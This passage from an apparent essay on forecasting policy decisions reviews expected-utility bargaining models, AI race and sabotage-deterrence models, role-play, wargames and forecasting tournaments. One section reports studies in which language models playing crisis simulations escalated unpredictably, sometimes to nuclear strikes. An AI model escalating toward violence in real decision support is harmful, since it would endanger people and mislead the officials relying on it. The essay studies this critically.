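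The model then repeats the calculation with an estimate of each actor's willingness to take risks, inferred from the actors' positions. It treats an actor as cautious if the actor's rivals have little to gain by challenging it. Each actor then chooses among the offers it has received. It may have to accept the one that the strongest rival can enforce, but when offers are equally enforceable, it takes the one that requires the smallest move. The next round begins from the actors' new positions. The analyst stops when the forecast settles, or earlier if the parties seem unwilling to bear the burden of more talks.

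In 1994, Bueno de Mesquita published an example in which European governments negotiated how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and Luxembourg wanted four years, while France, Italy and Britain wanted ten. The model forecast a delay of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks dragged on, and the governments settled on 8.83. The weighted mean of the ratings used in the model is 7.4, so simulating the bargaining improved the forecast in this case.

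### The 2011 model

The newer model keeps the line and the three ratings but uses them much more extensively, and it requires a fourth rating, resolve. Confusingly, a higher resolve score means a more flexible actor. An actor that refuses any compromise scores 0, and one that would accept any deal rather than none scores 100.

Actors in this version are unsure whether a rival is a hawk or a dove. A hawk would rather force its will on others than compromise, even at some loss to itself, while a dove would rather compromise. Actors are also unsure whether a rival will fight back or give in when others try to coerce it. Each actor starts by giving each possibility a 50% probability and revises these probabilities as the bargaining goes on, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

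In the original model, challengers demanded that a rival adopt their whole position. In the revised model, they can propose a compromise, and the model searches for an offer that leaves the rival indifferent between fighting and settling. It excludes offers that would require a bigger move than the rival's resolve score allows. The forecast is the weighted mean of the remaining offers, averaged with the means from the rounds just before and after, which should avoid the sudden jumps of a median.

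In Bueno de Mesquita's model, actors look only one round ahead, and bargaining ends when the model projects that their combined welfare would fall in the next round. He calls rules like this one arbitrary, but he needs them because real negotiators don't know how many meetings they will hold, so they can't work backward from the last one as a textbook game requires.

Critics have complained that his models ignore experts' uncertainty about the ratings. He replies that he has long reported a 95% range around the forecast, which he gets by rerunning the models many times with slightly different inputs. That is good practice, and an analyst can do the same with a weighted mean in a spreadsheet. But the range reflects only uncertainty about the ratings, so it would be just as narrow if the analyst had left out an important actor.

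### What the 90% figure measured

Admirers of the model often cite a finding that it was right 90% of the time. The figure comes from a 1995 study by Stanley Feder, a longtime CIA analyst, who compared the model's forecasts with those of the agency's own specialists. Feder called a forecast "on target" if it pointed to roughly the right outcome and a "bull's-eye" if it was exactly right.

The model's forecasts were on target about 90% of the time, and so were those of the specialists who supplied the ratings. The model was more precise, according to Bueno de Mesquita (2010) in *Judging Judgment*. It hit the bull's-eye about 60% of the time, and the specialists did so half as often. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who later tested game theorists against role-players, had cited the tie at 90% as evidence that the model did no better than the experts. Bueno de Mesquita objected that Green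 had left out the bull's-eyes. He added that Feder found the model was right when it and the specialists disagreed.

The objection accurately describes what Feder reported. If the figures are sound, the model used the specialists' own knowledge to make sharper forecasts than they made unaided. But part of the gap may come from the format. In a profile published by the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita is a senior fellow, Feder says that the CIA's written analyses were vague even when they were right. Vague analyses can't count as bull's-eyes, so it would have been better to compare the model with specialists who gave a number on the same 0-to-100 line. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone asked them for one.

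Outsiders can't check the figures either. The CIA has declassified some of the questions, such as what Pakistan would do about the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan and who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, but not the years in which it asked them. The number of cases is also unclear. Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 paper refers to more than 1,700, while Feder, in the Hoover profile, describes a test on "scores of issues". Bueno de Mesquita also concedes in his paper that the meaning of the 90% is "not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments do not explain how they measured accuracy.

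The most serious criticism came from Tetlock, who argued that a 90% hit rate is no achievement if the questions were as easy as predicting no rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita answered that the CIA's questions were difficult and controversial, and several on the declassified list plainly were. But a controversial question can still be easy to forecast, because governments can argue about a policy for years without changing it. Without the dates and the forecasts, nobody can calculate how often a no-change forecast would have been right.

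The commercial record is even harder to judge. The 2007 Hoover profile credits Bueno de Mesquita with more than 2,000 accurate predictions. It says his firm charged at least $50,000 per project and kept its current client list confidential. It also cites a study of 21 European decisions that put the probability of a correct forecast at 97%. This can't be a simple hit rate, since 20 correct out of 21 is 95% and 21 out of 21 is 100%.

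Forecasts published in advance are better evidence. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita wrote that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would dominate Iranian politics after Khomeini, who had already chosen someone else as successor. Five years later Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani president. The forecast was impressive, but one success doesn't show how often such forecasts are right.

*Judging Judgment* also reports a test of the newer model against a forecast of no change. Bueno de Mesquita gave the model 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it project how democratic each would be in every year to 2008. On a 100-point scale, its average error from 1981 to 1990 was 16 points, twice that of the no-change forecast. From 2001 to 2008, its average error was 19 points, compared with 29 for the no-change forecast. The later result is encouraging, but he ran the test after the fact,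 and many countries became more democratic in those decades, so a crude guess that the world would drift toward democracy might also have beaten the no-change forecast.

### Tests on European Union decisions

The most informative public tests use European Union decisions. Researchers interviewed more than 150 experts, mostly officials, about 66 proposals under discussion in 1999 and 2000, which raised 162 disputed issues. For each issue, the experts placed the member governments, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the eventual outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. Several teams ran rival models on the same data.

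In *Evidence with insight*, the closing chapter of a 2006 book on the project, Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén report that the most accurate model was the weighted mean, which weights each position by power times salience. Bueno de Mesquita's original model was much less accurate, and only slightly better than models based on the formal voting rules, which did worst. The original model had matched or narrowly beaten its rivals in a 1994 test on a small set of European decisions, a result Schneider and colleagues attribute to luck.

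They also attribute the failure to the way European governments bargain. These governments negotiate with one another constantly and prefer unanimous decisions even when a majority could outvote the rest. A government that concedes today expects others to return the favor, so threats are uncommon, and a model based on threats gives misleading predictions. The weighted mean fits this kind of politics better. Christopher Achen, a political scientist on the project, showed that under certain assumptions it approximates the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximizes the product of all the parties' gains over having no deal.

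Bueno de Mesquita later ran the 2011 model on the same 162 issues and on nine others for which experts had also rated resolve. The table gives the average error in points when every actor has equal power.

| Method | 9 issues with resolve ratings | 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on | All 162 issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 model | 8.9 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Original model | 21.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 |
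| Weighted mean | 11.8 | 19.4 | 22.5 |
| Median | 29.4 | 19.8 | 28.2 |

On the full set, the newer model and the weighted mean are practically tied. The newer model did better on the 37 issues where governments had no existing policy to fall back on. Bueno de Mesquita argues that these issues are a fairer test because governments in that position have more reason to use pressure. He had to give every actor the same resolve score on these issues, which put the model at a disadvantage, but he also chose the subset after the outcomes were known.

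The model did best on the nine issues, but that result is also the weakest evidence. With so few cases, the model's average error is uncertain by about 2.7 points, nearly as much as its lead over the weighted mean. The lead also depended on the experts' extra rating, for resolve. When Bueno de Mesquita set that rating to 50 for everyone, the model's average error rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice that of the weighted mean.

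In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer applied a different model to the 162 issues, a Nash bargaining solution adapted to take account of salience, and reduced the average error to 19.5 points. For comparison, answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25 if outcomes were spread evenly along the line. None of the five methods the paper compared came within 10 points of the outcome on more than 46% of the issues.

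Small differences between the methods may not mean much. Three-quarters of the recorded outcomes are multiples of ten, which suggests that the experts were using a rough scale. Slapin, in *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union*, argues that once we account for measurement error, the data can't distinguish between most of the models. That makes it hard to justify an elaborate model over a weighted mean for this sort of bargaining, but it doesn't show that the elaborate models are useless.

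The European project included only proposals that ended in a decision, so its results don't measure how well any method predicts deadlock. Someone forecasting an AI rule therefore needs to estimate separately whether one will pass. The combined forecast might be a 30% chance that a rule passes, with a strictness of about 51 if it does.

Deals that span several issues are also hard to model. Bueno de Mesquita warns that his models are less likely to work where the same actors meet repeatedly and trade votes. If a senator supports an AI rule in exchange for help with a farm bill, a model that only places senators on a scale of AI policy positions won't show why the senator changed position.

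### Rebuilding the original model

For years, other researchers could not test the original model independently because they did not have the code. Bueno de Mesquita said that his former firm owned it, but that his papers contained enough of the mathematics for others to build something close. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for the Australian defense department's research agency, set out to do this. They found the description scattered over about two decades of publications, with changes of notation, missing definitions and contradictory formulas.

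Their version partly reproduced the 1994 car example. For Belgium and France, it put every rival that Bueno de Mesquita had plotted in the same quarter of the chart as he did, so it matched his results on who expected to gain from a challenge and who expected to lose. His chart for the Netherlands did not match their results for that country but did match their results for Luxembourg, so they concluded that the published chart was wrong. Their results for an example from a 1997 paper were very different from the published ones.

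Scholz and colleagues' other findings matter more to anyone using the model. One input is the probability that a rival will stay put if nobody challenges it, which Bueno de Mesquita sets at 50% when there is no independent estimate. Scholz and colleagues needed 100% to reproduce the 1994 charts, and switching to 50% moved Greece and Belgium into different quarters. The median forecast also kept changing between rounds. It was 8.4 years after the first round and 9.9 after each of the next four, then fell to 7.4 and rose again, so the reported forecast would have depended on when the analyst stopped.

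These problems may come from the reconstruction rather than the original code, and only a comparison of the two could show which. They also concern the older model. Bueno de Mesquita has since put versions of the newer model online, including one for students and academic researchers. Others can now test its forecasts, which is a real improvement, although his 2011 paper doesn't give all the rules the model uses to update costs, power and salience.

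### Models of AI races

A second group of game-theoretic models addresses AI directly. They are meant to show how incentives could push companies or states toward danger, and they don't use expert ratings to predict a particular decision. The best-known example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who were connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

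"Racing to the Precipice" (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. The winner's precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

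The effect of enmity is easiest to see with two teams that know each other's capability. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and takes precaution s. To overtake, the follower must reduce its own precaution to just below s − d, so winning that way is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice if:

s − d > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > d/e

The leader can therefore choose a precaution level of at most d/e, the lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the maximum is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, the maximum falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

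Armstrong and his coauthors also found that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the leader's precaution equals its lead if both teams know both capabilities. That lead averages one-third, so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a precaution of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one-half. Adding teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

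The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody can measure the enmity between two real AI companies on the model's scale or say how much a safety test would slow them down in its units. No race of this kind has finished, so there are no outcomes to compare with the percentages. The model does support the conditional claim that if the first team to finish gains a decisive prize and precaution slows teams down, greater enmity makes teams take fewer precautions. An official could reasonably cite that as a reason to reduce hostility between developers. But the model can't be used to estimate the probability that the official's government will do so, because it doesn't include governments.

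### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a state close to building AI far beyond human ability would frighten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centers. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try. The three call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI states.

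They make the case in words rather than by solving a game, but a simplified version of the rival's decision fits in one line. Sabotage is worthwhile if:

p × k × L > R

Here p is the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will cause it a serious loss, k is the chance that sabotage would prevent that loss, L is the size of the loss, and R is the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Suppose L is 100, R is 10 and k is 50%. The rival should sabotage the project if it puts p above 20%. If the project's owners spread the work over more sites and k falls to 25%, the threshold doubles to 40%.

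The argument can therefore imply either an attack or restraint, depending on four quantities that outsiders can't observe. Two rivals with the same intelligence reports might also disagree about p. Even if an attack would be worthwhile, deterrence works only if the state building the AI recognizes this beforehand and believes it can't hide the project.

A forecaster can still use the inequality to decide which news should change an estimate. Better concealment or dispersed data centers would make sabotage less likely to work, and evidence of a sudden technical lead would give rivals more reason to try it. But the starting probability has to come from another source, such as the short record of attacks on nuclear programs.

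## Role-play, wargames and structured analogies

In a simulated interaction, people play the parties to a dispute, so no expert has to rate each party's power and priorities. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from Kesten Green, who criticized Bueno de Mesquita's 90% figure, and J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School (not the Stuart Armstrong who modeled AI races).

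### Two disguised conflicts

Green collected real conflicts, changed the names and asked participants to pick the outcome from a fixed list. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reprints the briefs, which were at most two pages long.

One case is set in the late 1960s in "Histavia", a small, crowded country that buys work from struggling artists for up to a year each. Members of the main artists' union have occupied the most valuable room in the national museum and won't leave until the government relaxes the program's entry rules and lets artists stay in it indefinitely. Two officials concerned about an election meet two union leaders. The six listed outcomes range from ending the program to granting both demands. Histavia represents the Netherlands, where the government granted both.

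In the other, "Midistan" has dammed a river that its neighbor "Deltaland" needs for its farms. Both have moved troops to the border, and Deltaland has threatened to bomb the dam. The two foreign ministers, each with a military adviser, meet a mediator from a richer country. The meeting can end with Midistan releasing more water, Deltaland bombing the dam or Deltaland declaring war. The scenario is based on the 1975 dispute between Syria and Iraq over the Euphrates, in which Syria released more water.

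The other six conflicts were a nurses' pay dispute, a threatened strike by American football players, a quarrel over one employee's pay grade, a hostile takeover bid, a plan to sell appliances through supermarkets, and a manufacturer's decision on new plants.

### Running a simulated interaction

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how to run a role-play. The organizer writes a short description of the conflict, a paragraph or so on each role and a list of possible decisions. Each player reads their role before the description, so that they see the conflict from that party's side. Allies can confer in private before meeting the other side. Players may improvise as long as they stay in character and don't contradict the brief. Most sessions lasted between half an hour and an hour. If a group ran out of time, each player wrote down the decision they thought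 the group would have reached.

The organizer then repeats the exercise with new groups and takes the most common decision as the forecast. For a dispute over an AI release rule, the organizer could use ten groups of four students, with the students in each group playing the executive, the companies, the legislature and the safety groups. Green estimated that ten role-plays cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 hours to research and write the description.

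### What the experiments found

The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were right. It combines the results from Green's *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005) with those of Green and Armstrong, who asked experts to forecast the same eight conflicts.

| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Experts, unaided | Game theorists | Experts with structured analogies | Student role-players |
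|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Football pay | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Supermarket plan | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
| Takeover bid | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| New plants | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Water dispute | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
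| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Few people expect this ranking. Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, managers and police educators, to guess how often each method would be right. The median guesses were 30% for unaided novices, 40% for novices in a role-play and 50% for game theorists.

Role-players predicted decisions more accurately than game theorists in all eight conflicts. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen once in 256 tries. The most common decision in each set of role-plays was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common choice.

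Expertise made little difference to accuracy. Conflict experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, compared with 31% for students. Game theorists with five or more years' experience were right 29% of the time, compared with 38% for those with less experience.

Armstrong's explanation is that role-play is more realistic. Someone who reads about the sit-in has to imagine how the officials and the union will respond to each other, while players in a role-play see each response as it happens. Only 5% of the students who used unaided judgment expected the government to grant both demands, but 29% of the role-plays ended that way. The results fit this explanation, though no experiment varied the realism while holding everything else constant.

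The share of role-plays that end in a given decision can also serve as a rough probability of that decision. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) describes how Armstrong and a colleague had people role-play a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. In the exercise, 42% of the role-plays ended with the contract canceled, while unaided judgment put the chance at 12%. The real parties did cancel it, so the role-play forecast has a Brier score of 0.34 and the unaided forecast 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. This is only one case, and both forecasts were below 50%, but the higher figure would have given both sides more reason to prepare for a cancellation.

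### How far to trust the results

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers picked them. Only two involved national governments, and the role-players had their worst and best results on those two, 29% and 90%. The 62% average is therefore a poor guide to how well role-play would forecast a government's decision.

The first experiment also included a sixth conflict, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. Game theorists did better on it than role-players, 84% to 76%. Armstrong argued for leaving it out because nobody played the consumers on the other side, so the players weren't simulating an interaction. That's a reasonable rule, and he had already written that role-play suits interactions best, but it removes the only conflict on which game theorists did better. With it included, the averages over nine conflicts are about 37% for game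 theorists and 63% for role-players, which is still a wide gap.

Armstrong judged that the design, if anything, favored the game theorists. They were volunteers who knew that Green would publish their names, while many of the role-players were students in class who may not have taken the exercise seriously. But Armstrong was not neutral, since he had helped collect much of the earlier role-play data. He also writes that, with the journal editor's permission, he told Green the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns.

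Another commentator, Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might forecast some types of conflict better than others. Green responded by adding three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists had tried to predict: the takeover bid, the pay grade dispute and the water dispute. Green reports that game theorists were right 39% of the time on these three, up from 26% on the earlier five. Role-players were right 63% of the time on the new conflicts.

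The experiments may not have tested game theory. Green emailed 558 addresses for the first study, and 21 game theorists made forecasts. They spent about 40 minutes on each conflict, and nothing suggests that they built formal models. Five economics students gave the game theorists' explanations an average of 2.2 out of 10 for applying game theory. Answers that showed more knowledge of the theory were right more often, 48% against 33%, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiments therefore show how well game theorists forecast from a short brief, but they don't test the expected utility model, which relies on ratings from experts who know the case.

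The multiple-choice format probably made the task easier than real forecasting. Researchers wrote the options for six of the eight conflicts after they were over, so they could include something close to the real decision. An analyst working on a live dispute may leave the eventual decision off the list. The options also had no dates, while most questions about AI policy have a deadline. A role-play might correctly show that a government will give in to a company's demands without showing whether it will do so this year or in five years.

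Independent replication would settle more than further argument. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, his reply to the commentators, Green (2002) stood by the result but said it would be valuable for advocates of game theory to repeat the study. Three years later, he had still found no research comparing the methods except his own and Armstrong's.

Even if the method works, decision-makers may not believe the results. Green describes a New Zealand electricity company, Contact Energy, whose managers role-played their competitors before the government split up the industry's main generator. The players' behaviour was so far from what the executives thought sensible that they ignored the result. One of the managers later said that, "to our cost", the exercise had foretold what happened.

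### Structured analogies

People often reason about a new dispute by comparing it to an old one, but they tend to stop at the first comparison that supports what they already think. Green and Armstrong designed a procedure to make them look further:

1. The organizer writes a short, accurate description of the conflict, with a list of possible outcomes, and recruits at least five experts who are likely to know of similar cases.
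2. Each expert, working alone, describes as many similar cases as possible.
3. The expert lists how each case resembles and differs from the current one and rates its similarity from 0 to 10.
4. The expert records which outcome on the list is closest to what happened in each case.
5. The organizer applies a rule, chosen in advance, to turn these answers into a forecast.

In the experiment, each expert's forecast was the outcome of the case that the expert rated most similar. For the takeover bid, one expert listed a bank takeover, rated 8, a merger of government agencies, rated 4, and a merger of two facilities, rated 3. The bank case implied a successful takeover at about the price first offered, so that became the forecast. The bidder actually bought only the target's mobile phone business, the outcome implied by the facilities merger.

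The structured-analogies forecasts were right 46% of the time overall, compared with 32% for unaided experts. (*Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (Green, 2003) gives 45%, based on fewer forecasts.) They were right 56% of the time when the expert could think of two or more cases, and 60% when the expert also had direct experience of the closest one. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, so its margin of error is around 20 points either way.

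The fixed rule was useful because experts didn't always follow their own evidence. In 22 forecasts, the expert described similar cases and then predicted a different outcome. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45%. More elaborate rules that combined all the cases were less accurate than the simple one, at 39% or 40%.

Some of the advantage of structured analogies over unaided judgment may come from differences between the experts rather than from the procedure. Green and Armstrong didn't assign experts at random, and they moved anyone who couldn't think of a similar case into the unaided group. The experts left in the analogies group may have known more about disputes of that kind. The experts they moved were right 34% of the time, slightly more than the other unaided experts, so moving them did not inflate the gap.

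*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa et al., 2014) later tested a simplified version of structured analogies, without Green or Armstrong's involvement. Experts predicted how many people would take part in two programs run by a European government, and how quickly. One program offered students up to €400 toward a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. Analogies improved accuracy by only 8.4% over unaided judgment. A group of five experts who compared similar cases over dinner and agreed on a forecast did 54.4% better, but that result is hard to interpret because there was only one such group and five questions. The simplified version also let the experts make the final forecast themselves, which the earlier results suggest is a mistake. The questions were about how the public would respond to a policy, not what a government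 would decide.

Structured analogies could still be useful for AI policy, because an expert can use the method with three similar disputes, which are too few to calculate a base rate. However, people remember dramatic events more easily than events that nearly happened. If asked about a government seizing an AI model, an expert will probably think of companies that governments did seize before thinking of seizures that officials discussed and dropped. An organizer can reduce this bias by asking each expert for at least one case in which the government considered acting and didn't.

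### What crisis games can show

Governments have long used role-play in the form of wargames. In a crisis game, officials or outside experts play national leaders, and a control team tells them how events unfold after each round of decisions. The stakes and the players are more realistic than in a student role-play, but most crisis games aren't designed to produce forecasts.

Wargames can sometimes give a correct warning. In September 1964 the Pentagon ran SIGMA II, a game in which senior American officials played out an escalation of the war in Vietnam. In the game, bombing the North failed to make Hanoi back down. The United States began sustained bombing the following year, with the same result. But nobody has a full list of the games whose results proved wrong, and many records remain classified.

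Wargame records are better evidence of how officials think than of what they will do. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Reid Pauly (2018) studied the records of 26 American political-military games and found that elite players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. Real leaders have shown the same restraint since 1945, which suggests that games can capture some of what holds leaders back, but not that a game can predict what a particular leader will do in a particular crisis.

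The outcome of a single game may depend on one forceful player or on a control team's ruling. Repeating the game reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If seven of ten games end in a military strike, the 95% range for the underlying rate is about 35% to 93%. That rate applies only to the scenario as written. The designers decided there would be a crisis, so the game can't show how likely one is. Players also know that nobody will die and that they won't have to face voters afterward, which could make them bolder than real leaders.

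### Language models as players

A language model can play the same crisis hundreds of times at little cost. This would solve the problem of small samples if models reliably behaved like the officials they simulate, but the evidence so far suggests that they don't.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had five language models play out simulated crises. In each run, one model controlled eight fictional nations and chose their actions, which ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated to some degree, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases models launched nuclear weapons.

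That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to both 214 national security experts and language models. The two groups broadly agreed on many choices but differed significantly on particular actions. When the models simulated a discussion among team members, the members were implausibly agreeable. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. This is a serious weakness in a forecasting tool, because analysts also want to simulate the character of the decision-makers.

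In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set three newer models against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Pauly's officials were reluctant to use them, but the comparison isn't fair because the scenarios, rules and available moves were different. The contrast is still a good reason not to treat the share of model-run games that end in war as a probability of war.

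Companies have since released more capable models, which may play differently. To find out whether any of them can forecast, researchers could repeat Green's experiment with models in the roles. They would need new conflicts, since accounts of the old ones may be in a model's training data and the model could recognize them despite the disguise. Unresolved disputes would be safest, with the forecasts recorded before the outcome is known.

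### Playing out the race to advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. Teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies. Over several rounds they set policies and decide which technologies to pursue, while facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years.

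Players often fell into races that made the simulated world less stable. International agreements also emerged repeatedly but tended to come under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. Governments and companies had trouble reconciling their interests.

None of these findings can be scored as forecasts, because they describe patterns in play without giving probabilities, deadlines or resolution criteria. "Agreements come under strain" would fit almost any future in which governments sign an agreement. The organizers could get scorable forecasts by writing questions before the games begin, such as whether the United States and China will sign a binding limit on training AI models before 2030, and then counting the games in which the answer is yes. If it were yes in 9 of 43 games, the forecast would be 21%.

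Forecasters would need to treat that number with caution, because the games share the same rules and many of the same facilitators, so they aren't 43 independent pieces of evidence. If the rules make agreements easy to reach, every game will make them look more likely than they are. Organizers could check for this by including a few questions that will resolve within a year, such as whether a government will introduce a particular export control, and comparing the players' decisions with what the government does.

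## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

Tetlock began scoring political experts' forecasts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock had noticed respected analysts disagreeing about how the Cold War was going and what would come next.

Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists gave probabilities for events one, three or five years ahead, inside and outside their own fields. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, summarizes the book as finding that experts working in their own field struggled to beat people from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators.

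Tetlock rejects the claim that experts do no better than chimps throwing darts, an exaggeration of his findings that reviewers often made. But the experts he studied did poorly against base rates on some topics, including policy changes, so an AI policy specialist's unaided forecast needs to be checked against a base rate.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, started a tournament called ACE to find better ways of forecasting world events. Five university and industry teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, won. Two of its researchers, Barbara Mellers and Michael Horowitz, described the work for the politics site Good Authority.

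The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and well above average intelligence and political knowledge. Over two years they made more than 150,000 predictions on about 200 events, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on 31 January 2012. They saw their scores and leaderboard rankings as each question closed, feedback that political analysts rarely get.

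Some forecasters did very well and others did no better than guessing, and these differences were fairly stable over the two years. The accurate ones tended to be open-minded and to look for evidence against their own views. They also answered more questions, spent longer on them and updated their forecasts more often. Controlled experiments showed that training in probability helped, as did working in teams that shared information and argued over their reasons. Mellers and Horowitz don't say how large either gain was.

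Each year the project labeled the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and put them together in elite teams. Their scores improved the next year instead of falling back toward the average, as would be expected if they had been lucky. This suggests skill, although some of the improvement may have come from having better teammates.

The project also had to turn many forecasts into one. Its most accurate method took the latest forecast from selected forecasters and gave more weight to those with better records, relevant expertise and promising results on psychological tests. It then sharpened the average by pushing it toward 0 or 1. A common formula for this is:

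sharpened forecast = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the weighted average, and any a above 1 makes it more extreme. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 50%, and the first gets twice the weight. Their weighted average is 70%, and with a equal to 2 the sharpened forecast is 84%.

Sharpening is useful because an average can be too cautious when forecasters have different information. Two people might start at even odds and then each learn something different that justifies 70%. Anyone who knew both facts would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and say 84%, but the average is still 70%. If both people had read the same article instead, 70% would be right and sharpening would overshoot. The organizers therefore have to set a to the value that worked best on past questions.

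In one experiment, the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to state probabilities in a poll or to trade in a prediction market, and asked both groups about 261 events. Strijbis, Bucher and Volpi note in *How accurate are forecasts on geopolitical events from human collectives?* that the market prices were more accurate than the poll's simple average in both seasons. The poll was more accurate only after the researchers had weighted and sharpened its forecasts.

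### Did volunteers beat intelligence analysts?

The project's most famous result is that volunteer superforecasters using public information had about 30% less forecasting error than intelligence analysts with access to secrets. This doesn't mean they were right 30% more often; a 30% improvement would lower a Brier score from 0.20 to 0.14.

The evidence comes from a comparison by Seth Goldstein and colleagues on 139 questions. The analysts' forecasts came from the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM), an internal market in which staff traded with points instead of money. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (Yagudin and Arb, 2022) reviewed the study and found that the headline result depends on which of the project's methods is compared with the ICPM.

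| Good Judgment Project method | Accuracy compared with the ICPM |
|---|---|
| Best weighted and sharpened poll | About 30% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average of forecasters | Notably worse |

So the advantage came at least partly from how the project combined its forecasts. The gap might have been much smaller if the analysts had answered a poll and their answers had been weighted and sharpened too.

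The winning method drew on thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters, so it wasn't a test of superforecasters either. The reviewers, like some of the project's own researchers, originally described it as a superforecaster result, but they corrected their text after a reader objected. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only group. Goldstein and colleagues also picked the method after seeing the results of about 20 methods, though they reply that several others came within 2% of it.

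It is unclear how much the ICPM's traders knew about the questions they bet on. Analysts specialize, and a specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the ruble. A classified market also has few possible traders, which makes its prices less reliable.

The scoring may also have favored the volunteers. The tournament averaged the daily Brier scores for each question over the days it stayed open. Suppose a question runs for 100 days but closes early if the event happens, and the event has a 10% chance of happening on day 10 and no chance on any other day. Each of the first ten days counts for a tenth of the question's score if the event happens, but only a hundredth if it doesn't. A forecaster would therefore get the best expected score by saying 53% on those days, not 10%. The project rewarded its poll forecasters under this rule, while the ICPM's traders had no such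 incentive.

None of this shows that analysts are better. The only study that technicalities and colleagues found comparing the pooled forecasts of forecasters with those of experts, then unpublished, put the forecasters ahead by about 3%. A later comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found superforecasters and subject experts equally accurate overall.

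### Reading probabilities into intelligence reports

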